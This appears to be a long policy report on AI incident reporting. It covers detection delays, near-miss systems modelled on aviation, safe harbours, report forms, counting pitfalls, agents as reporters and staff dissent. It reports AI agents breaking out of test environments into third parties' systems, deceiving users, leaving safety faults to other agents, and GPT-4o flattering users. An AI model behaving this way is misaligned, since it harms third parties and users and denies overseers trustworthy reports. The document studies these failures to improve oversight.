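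Slow detection is common. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a test in January 2026, and that Anthropic found out only in August. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, which staff came across while compiling material for METR. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Both periods are counted from the breach, so they don't show how long detection took and how long the companies spent deciding what to do. By contrast, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped on 20 September, although the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

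A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident may discourage it from looking for incidents. A developer that searches its old transcripts thoroughly takes on reporting duties and bad publicity that it would have avoided by never reviewing them. Anthropic's review was mostly a search for events that no law required it to find, and the 72-day figure is public because Anthropic did that review.

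The reporting deadline cannot depend on the victim recognizing the incident either. The police had the tip in their records from the first day, but the name and contact fields were blank, and nothing showed that it came from an AI model. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion into its systems, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. Security teams look for the traces a break-in leaves, but a false tip from an AI model looks like any other false tip.

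Shortening the time between an incident and its discovery requires a duty to look for incidents. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance after sale, and OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would create a duty to look for incidents in models during training and evaluation. A simpler step would be to ask for the date of discovery. SB 53 requires the report to give the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it. Without the discovery date, the state can't tell from the report whether the developer met the 15-day deadline or how long it took to notice the incident.

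The second interval involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. After 48 hours a company may know little more than that something happened, and an early account of the cause is often wrong. The AI Act allows for this by accepting an incomplete initial report, and SB 53 does so by accepting amended reports. A short deadline does little harm to accuracy if the first report need only be a warning, which is what an affected party most needs to protect its systems.

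The laws set almost no limits on the third interval. A report to California's emergency office is confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so, as KQED points out, a company can tell the state about an incident without the public finding out. The office must publish anonymised and aggregated information every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first annual report could be nearly empty even if companies are complying, because the reporting threshold is so high that the Hugging Face breach did not reach it.

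## Collecting near misses and anomalies that no law requires anyone to report

The reporting laws leave out almost every event that harms nobody, including the visa forms and the wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time. Aviation collects reports of such events, partly because of a crash on 1 December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to TWA.

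### The case for collecting minor events

The case for collecting near misses and anomalies rests on three claims: minor events are far more common than disasters, they share causes with disasters, and people will report them if it is safe.

Minor events are more common than serious ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. That contested number goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers treated this as a law and concluded that halving minor accidents would halve the major ones. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records have not survived,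 and any such ratio depends on the hazard. People slip on wet floors thousands of times for each death, whereas touching a high-voltage line is often fatal. Nobody has established a ratio for AI systems either. Minor events are still worth collecting, because a hospital that learns only from deaths will have very few cases to learn from.

Only some minor events share causes with disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, but managers could learn little about an overfilled tower with faulty instruments by counting falls and cuts. A provider could likewise collect thousands of a chatbot's mistakes about history without learning anything about agents that leave their test environment. A shared cause is much more plausible when the minor event followed the same course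 as the disaster but had a luckier ending, as with the two airliners. A near-miss report is therefore most useful if it records what stopped the harm.

The third claim, about willingness, is the weakest. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason individuals don't report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. Legal protection should help with that fear. But HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 study by the inspector general of the US health department, found that staff reports captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients. Hospital administrators said staff had not considered 61% of all the events reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may have been slow to mention fear, but legal protection doesn't help staff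 recognize which events to report. For AI, this suggests that examples of what to report could matter as much as promises of immunity.

A reporting system can also receive too many reports. Wei and Heim warn that a system with a very low threshold fills up with reports of doubtful value, particularly complaints about the product. Automatic monitors add to the load because people have to check the alerts, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. If a provider handled 100 million conversations a day and its monitor flagged one in 10,000, staff would have 10,000 alerts to read every day. The usual solution is to collect widely and investigate selectively, as NASA's aviation reporting system does.

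### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence. It pays NASA, which has no such power, to run the reporting system. A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and look for hazards that need urgent attention. They can phone the reporter with questions, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous.
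3. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, with a date stamp, and removes identifying details from the rest.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, the reporter can show the stamped slip. The FAA then waives the penalty, although it may still record the violation.
5. NASA alerts the organisations that can fix an urgent hazard. It also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and adds a selection of the reports to a public database.

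The immunity covers only inadvertent violations that the person reported within ten days, and only if the FAA has not found that person in violation in the previous five years. A pilot who deliberately flies too low therefore gets no immunity by reporting it. The immunity also excludes accidents, crimes and a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

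The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They also point out that a regulator may prefer not to ask for reports that make its own work look bad, a problem mostly avoided by having a separate body receive the reports.

Still, the design does not guarantee that companies will take part. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

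### Which features would carry over to AI

Reports could easily go to a body other than the regulator. NIST, which writes standards and cannot fine AI companies, already receives voluntary reports under the federal practices of October 2026. The practice of sending lessons back to the field would also transfer well to AI, since thousands of deployers share the same few models.

Removing names from reports would protect a nurse at one of several thousand hospitals much better than it would protect a frontier developer. Only a handful of companies run tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, so anyone in the field could probably guess which company a detailed report came from. The organization receiving the reports could delay publication and combine several cases, but deployers would then get later and vaguer warnings.

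The immunity offered to pilots would need the most redesign. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take. AI engineers don't hold licences, so a regulator has no comparable penalty to waive. Engineers are more likely to fear their employers, who in turn fear lawsuits.

Wei and Heim list further obstacles. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Harm from a general-purpose model can occur in many industries at once, while the aviation system deals with only one. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but they barely exist in the AI industry. A close partnership between developers and a regulator, like the one in aviation, could lead the regulator to serve the developers' interests.

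Researchers disagree about whether near-miss reporting should stay voluntary. GovAI recommends extending mandatory regimes to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary but could be mandatory, and find a consensus that reporting one's own near misses should not lead to punishment. Regulators could require large developers to report while letting their staff, deployers and users report voluntarily. Experience with medical products suggests that voluntary reports alone would leave large gaps. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US regulator's central database.

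### Safe harbours for developers

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would add their own data, but this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says the main obstacle for companies is the legal risk of putting harms in writing. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending.

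Many companies therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make a company's own product safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it. And if nobody records why a requirement exists, a later engineer may remove it as unnecessary.

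GovAI wants governments to pilot a safe harbour, which would reduce the legal risk of reporting candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US think tank IAPS, proposes rules that protect companies from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also describes a financial alternative, in which developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. This gives them a reason to report without excusing anything they did, but a small deposit would matter little to a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit.

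The main objection to a safe harbour is that it shields negligence. Suppose a developer knows that its test machines can reach the internet, runs a hacking test anyway, and reports the resulting break-in the next morning. Under a broad safe harbour, the victim could lose any chance of compensation because the developer reported promptly. The aviation rules avoid this by covering only inadvertent violations, but inadvertence is harder to judge in a company than in a pilot who slips for a few seconds. A developer's failure may come from months of decisions by dozens of people, some of whom knew about the risk.

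A narrower protection would cover the report but not the facts in it. Plaintiffs could not use a company's frank account as evidence, but a court could still obtain the company's transcripts, logs and emails. A 2005 law gives US hospitals similar protection for reports to patient safety organisations. One drawback is that the health department's inspector general later had to leave out these protected reports when counting hospitals' voluntary reports. A reasonable pilot for AI would reduce the regulator's penalties, leave victims' claims unaffected, and withdraw the protection from any company that hid or destroyed evidence. Starting with a pilot makes sense because nobody knows how many more candid reports the protection would produce.

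### What a report should contain

A useful form lets someone who wasn't there understand the event and decide whether to investigate. The example below shows how the hospital's pharmacist might fill one in after catching the outdated dose.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Discharge assistant, version 4.2; version of the underlying model unknown |
| Context of use | Evening discharge from a busy ward; one nurse approves all the drafts |
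| Expected behaviour | The draft gives the current dose, 2.5 mg |
| Observed behaviour | The draft gave 5 mg, the dose before the doctor's change two days earlier |
| What stopped the harm | Pharmacist compared the sheet with the prescription |
| Design assumption in doubt | The nurse reads each draft before approving it |
| Evidence kept | Draft, prescription history and time of approval; the hospital has asked the supplier for the transcript |
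| Reporter's confidence | Certain that the dose was wrong; unsure whether the assistant received the change |

The field for the design assumption is unusual. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposed set of standard components for AI incident reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, those affected and the surrounding context. A pharmacist could fill in all of these without mentioning that the nurse had stopped reading the drafts. Sidhu and colleagues do want organisations to preserve registers of the assumptions behind their risk assessments. A form could list those assumptions to choose from, since few pharmacists know what the software company's engineers assumed.

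The confidence field lets people report early, before they are sure of the cause. One classification scheme for AI incidents already labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential". An analyst can then search for similar possible failures without counting them as established.

A nurse with thirty patients to discharge is unlikely to spend twenty minutes reporting a dosing error that was caught before it reached a patient. Software can fill in the version, the time and the transcript automatically, so that the nurse only has to describe what went wrong. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, because they think New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. A developer that releases its model's weights publicly cannot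 observe what happens on other people's machines, so only deployers and users can report incidents there.

### The OECD framework and the AI Incident Database

In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework, a set of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Governments can include these criteria in their own forms so that reports from different countries are comparable. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, is a collection of actual cases. McGregor writes that the database helped lay the foundations for the framework, and that the framework in turn prompted work on incident standards at two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO.

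The framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm. The database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, so the pharmacist's near miss would qualify. The database also hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same case differently, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. A statistician would probably prefer the OECD's fixed criteria, while an engineer looking for cases similar to a new failure would get more from the database.

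The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents and hazards from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, but it too depends mainly on press coverage, which it groups by event. Its *AI evaluation organizations* page, for example, lists 16 reports under a single incident, in which an Anthropic model reportedly compromised a real company's systems during a test. This dependence on the press is a serious weakness for learning from minor events, because newspapers don't cover a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for near misses in AI.

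A government database might fill the gap. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a call by The Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database to which companies could report. In June 2026, a bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, proposed to define the kinds of AI incident and create a way to report them to the federal government. McGregor suggests starting with security incidents, because they are less controversial and governments already have procedures for them, but this would leave out the hospital's near miss.

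### What current collections show and miss

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which the evaluation group METR compiled for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for that report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Yet the companies shared only two of the 44 cases privately. Another 18 come from METR's own tests of the companies' models, and 24 from public documents.

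Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes rather than how often its agents misbehave. The 44 cases are also not a complete count. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating and included only the most interesting. It says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

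Twenty-five of the cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the collection, which makes the absence of such cases less reassuring.

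Company filings add little to the public record. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies and examined the companies' annual, quarterly and special-event filings for the following 12 months. Four incidents appeared in the filings, and for another three the filings mentioned only a directly related legal consequence. The other 300 were not identifiable in them. Filings often contained general warnings about AI, but the warning matched both the technology and the harm for only 84 incidents.

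Money and formal legal action seem to have determined what companies disclosed. The seven cases include losses of about $304 million at Zillow, an American property company, and about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Of the 42 most severe incidents, 40 were missing from the filings. Investors therefore cannot rely on filings to find out how a company's AI has failed, though the omissions don't show that the companies broke the law, since they have to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. The study covers only incidents that had already become public, so it can't show how many never did.

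American hospitals provide the better model for measuring what incident collection misses, because the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) first counted harmful events independently. Reviewers read the medical records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018, identified 299 harmful events, and asked the hospitals whether they had captured them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that the hospitals had missed half. An earlier study found that hospitals captured 14% of events, but it counted only incident reports. The new study also counts other kinds of surveillance, so comparing the two doesn't show how much staff reporting has improved.

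Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the events hospitals captured, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. The equivalent for an AI provider is to search transcripts and monitor live use instead of waiting for someone to fill in a form. Of the 48 captured events with enough detail to tell whether an investigation took place, hospitals investigated only 17, and 11 of those investigations led to changes.

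HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals had reported to outside bodies only seven of the 79 captured events that no rule required them to report, excluding protected reports to patient safety organisations. Even when rules required a report, hospitals had made one for only five of 15 events, though both samples are small.

Capture rates can be much higher than this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Bird strikes often leave visible damage, and at least ten other systems supplement the main one. An AI agent's mistakes usually leave no visible damage, so AI reporting is likely to resemble hospital reporting more than aviation reporting unless somebody reads the transcripts.

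### Reading the counts

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how much people use the system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely people are to report the harm. In simplified form:

reports = use × harm per use × share reported

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in one year and 20 million in the next, while reports of harm rise from 200 to 300. The rate of reports has fallen by 25%, from 20 to 15 per million conversations, so the chatbot appears to have become safer if people reported the same share of harmful events in both years. If that share fell from 40% to 30%, the actual rate of harm did not change and was 50 events per million conversations in both years.

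Differences in reporting can also reverse a comparison between sites. Two hospitals might use the same assistant for the same number of discharges. If the first has 50 wrong doses and reports 40, while the second has 100 and reports 10, the first looks four times worse from the reports although it had half as many errors. A regulator that ranked hospitals by number of reports would penalise the one that reported more of its errors and give both a reason to report less.

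To correct for this, someone has to estimate the share of events that people report. A provider could have reviewers read a random sample of transcripts and check how many of the harmful events they find had already been reported. If they found 20 events and eight had already been reported, the estimated share would be 40%, and 100 reports would imply about 250 events. But with only 20 events, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 19% to 64%, so the true number could be from roughly 160 to 520.

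Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precisely worded question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure separately, and sort the result into four categories:

- escalating, where harm per exposure is rising and exposure is steady or rising
- mitigating, where exposure is rising but harm per exposure is not
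- concentrating, where fewer people are exposed but the harm per exposure is growing
- receding, where neither is growing

The chatbot above would count as mitigating if reporting habits had not changed. A case is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too poor to tell, including when experts' plausible estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

Their example shows how misleading a raw count can be. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, which covered two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were composite entries, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and these presumably account for most of the increase in cases. A company's decision to publish a number can therefore change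 the apparent amount of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### AI agents as reporters

An agent may come across a fault long before a person does, and it can fill in a report form in seconds. But agents in a team often leave a problem to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one experiment, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They had to choose between these goals because treating enough test patients to catch 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

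Single agents put more weight on catching sepsis than teams of one manager and eight programmers did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams using Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower for teams using Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. With two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

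In one remedy, which closely resembled a duty to report, the researchers told every programmer agent to escalate safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do. This did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work. A group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team.

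Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and they measured whether agents fixed a problem, not whether they told a human about it. In a second experiment, with software that recommended news articles, the gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. Still, an operator that wants reports from a team of agents would do well to make one named agent responsible for reporting, let it inspect and test everything, and let it contact a person outside the team directly.

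Agents' reports may also be dishonest. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this. More than half of METR's 44 cases involved some deception. Operators should therefore treat an agent's report as a lead to check against logs that the agent can't edit, and should not assume that nothing went wrong because no agent reported a problem. They can estimate how much their agents leave out by checking the reports against a random sample of transcripts.

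## Staff dissent as a source of safety information

Staff dissent is a recorded objection by someone inside the organisation to a safety judgement or a design assumption. The reports described so far all begin with an event, even if it is only a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught, but dissent can come before any event. After an afternoon on a busy ward, an engineer at the software company could have seen the weakness in the discharge assistant before its first day of use and written to the product manager, "A nurse with thirty discharges will not read these drafts."

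Unlike an incident report, dissent doesn't require that anything has happened. It also differs from a complaint about treatment. If the manager took the engineer off the project for writing the note, the engineer could complain about that, but an investigator would examine the manager's motives rather than the nurses' reading habits. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, to a regulator or the public. The note would become whistleblowing if the engineer sent it to the state attorney general. Most dissent stays inside the organisation and accuses nobody of breaking a rule.

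Logs can show that the assistant used an outdated dose, but only after it has done so. Monitors detect the failures they were set up to detect. A staff member can doubt that the list of failures is complete, or that users will behave as the designers expect, while every measurement still looks good. But such doubts are often vague, and a manager with a launch date has to decide how much weight to give them.

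### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the incident. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback and does not mention that anyone had doubts before the launch. Only the second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, mentions those doubts.

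OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

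Before the launch, OpenAI's usual automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process included no test for it.

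OpenAI then had to weigh good scores against its testers' subjective impressions, and it chose to launch the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, and thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model. A model trained to get good ratings will probably get them in a test too, whether or not its answers are good for the people rating them. The testers were judging the model against the company's written principles for its behaviour, so their unease added information that more ratings would not have supplied.

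OpenAI afterwards changed its launch rules. It promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block one, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. A tester's unease, which had no formal standing against a good score before April, can stop a launch under the new rules.

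Both accounts come from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake, and they omit how many testers objected, how strongly, and who decided to proceed. But companies rarely admit that they overrode their own experts, and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing this.

### How often the doubters are wrong

The GPT-4o testers are well known because they were right. If they had felt equally uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, people outside the company would probably never have heard about it. OpenAI's accounts don't include a count of such cases, so the testers' success rate is unknown.

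If serious faults are rare, even good testers will often be wrong when they object to an update. Suppose a company makes 50 updates a year, of which five have a serious fault. Its testers object to four of the five bad updates and nine of the 45 good ones. They have caught 80% of the faults with a false alarm rate of 20%, but nine of their 13 objections are mistaken.

If the company delayed an update by two weeks after every objection, it would accumulate 26 weeks of delay a year to avoid four bad launches. That is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than 3.25 times as much harm as a two-week delay (13 delays ÷ 4 bad launches), assuming that the extra time is enough to find the fault. Delaying the GPT-4o update would probably have met this condition easily, because OpenAI had expected users to find the update fairly subtle, so they would have lost little by waiting. Delaying an update that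 closes a security hole does more harm, because it leaves users exposed.

A company can also take an objection seriously without delaying the launch by two weeks. It could ask the tester for 20 answers that felt wrong, mix them with answers from the old version, and have colleagues compare them without knowing which version each came from. At two days each, 13 such inquiries a year would take 26 days. They would probably identify many of the false alarms, and when a doubt was justified, the company would have more specific evidence than a tester's feeling.

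A company could measure over time how reliable its dissenters are if it recorded every objection before launch, including the ones it rejected. It should not count an objection as mistaken just because the launch went well, since the objection may have led engineers to find and fix a fault. A better measure is whether investigating the objection revealed a fault.

### The debate over the Tumbler Ridge user

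On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that in June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI had flagged ChatGPT conversations in which this person described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, according to people familiar with the matter. The leaders decided not to.

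OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had banned the account but had not found the credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm that its criteria for contacting the police required. Fortune (2026), summarising the Journal's reporting, attributes the decision not to contact the police to the group of staff, but the Journal's own article attributes it to the leaders. The leaders overruled dissent only if the Journal's article is right; otherwise, the episode was an ordinary disagreement among reviewers.

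*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people who were at the school. They make a stronger allegation, that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and denied that public relations played any part. The province has also sued, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge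 shooting* (2026). Until those or other documents become public, outsiders cannot check what the objectors wrote or whether anyone answered them.

OpenAI's later policy change suggests that the objectors had noticed a real weakness. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister that the account had shown no "credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would have referred the account under the new criteria. The old criteria had in effect relied on the assumption that people who plan violence will reveal enough of the plan in their chats.

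The letter dates this change to "several months ago", which puts it before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the exact date. The timing matters because a company that loosens a criterion can recheck the cases it rejected under the old one. Reviewing every banned account might take too long, but a list of cases where staff had formally objected would be short. If OpenAI had kept such a list and checked it in autumn 2025, it might have referred the account before the attack.

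A referral might not have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police already knew the person, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Mistaken referrals also do harm. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes. A false alarm about a chatbot update wastes some time, but one about a person who was writing fiction or venting could bring armed officers to their door. Staff who object to a decision not to refer a user should therefore get a second review quickly, but their objection alone shouldn't trigger a referral.

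OpenAI's April post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers assess what the automated systems flag, and investigators examine the most serious cases using structured criteria, consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. The post includes no process for a reviewer who disagrees with a decision not to refer a case. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown by outcome, so it is impossible to tell how many false alarms the looser criteria produce. It plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

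### Dissent procedures at the NRC and NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has one of the most developed procedures for staff who disagree with a technical decision. It expects them to try an informal discussion first. Employees reviewing a draft document can decline to agree to it and attach their reasons. If they think an established agency position is wrong, they can file a differing professional opinion, in which they set out the position, explain their disagreement, and describe what could happen if the agency doesn't change it.

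A small panel of staff who did not work on the decision then studies the issue. The employee can propose candidates for one seat. The panel interviews the people involved and writes a report for a senior manager, who issues a decision with reasons. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to a more senior official, usually the agency's executive director. When the case is over, the agency can publish the file if the employee wants it to.

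Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than was assumed in its licence, and that it should not run until its owner had shown that vital equipment would survive. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. However, the agency had to explain in writing why it considered the assumption sound, and other engineers could read the explanation once the agency published the file.

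NASA rewrote its rules on dissent after losing the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. Without images, the engineers could not prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The board that investigated the accident found that the engineers had been expected to prove this, when managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

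NASA's current rules distinguish between people who disagree with a decision but can support it and people who consider the issue important enough to raise with higher management. Someone in the second group can ask for a formal dissent. If time allows, both sides write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The next level of management decides, and the decision goes into the project's records. The dissenter can appeal up to NASA's administrator. Engineering and safety officials also have a line of authority separate from that of the managers responsible for a project's cost and schedule.

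The joint paper is useful because the two sides have to find out where they disagree. In the GPT-4o case, such a paper might have recorded that everyone accepted the user ratings but disagreed about whether the ratings measured the right thing.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but, for the same reason, did not appeal. The shuttle landed safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right. A 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle could have justified the objections, and a safe landing would still have been 99% likely.

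### Channels at AI companies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, has separate procedures for misconduct and for "AI safety concerns". The second covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, so it would have covered the GPT-4o testers' concerns. Staff can report to the compliance team or through an anonymous line that lets the team reply without learning who they are. The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first.

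The policy's procedure for misconduct reports is much firmer than its procedure for safety concerns. Someone who reports misconduct should normally hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. The policy sets no deadline for safety concerns and states that their review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a board committee. The team tells an anonymous reporter when the review has ended but does not promise to give reasons.

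The team also limits itself to asking whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. A reviewer could easily have answered yes about the GPT-4o launch, because the decision-makers had the test scores, the user ratings and the testers' impressions, but weighed them badly. A review would have caught the problem only if the reviewer had counted the lack of a sycophancy test as a lack of sufficient information. OpenAI reasonably argues that safety questions often need a lot of context, so colleagues in the same meeting are better placed to settle them than a compliance officer. But this argument is weakest when those colleagues' judgement is in dispute.

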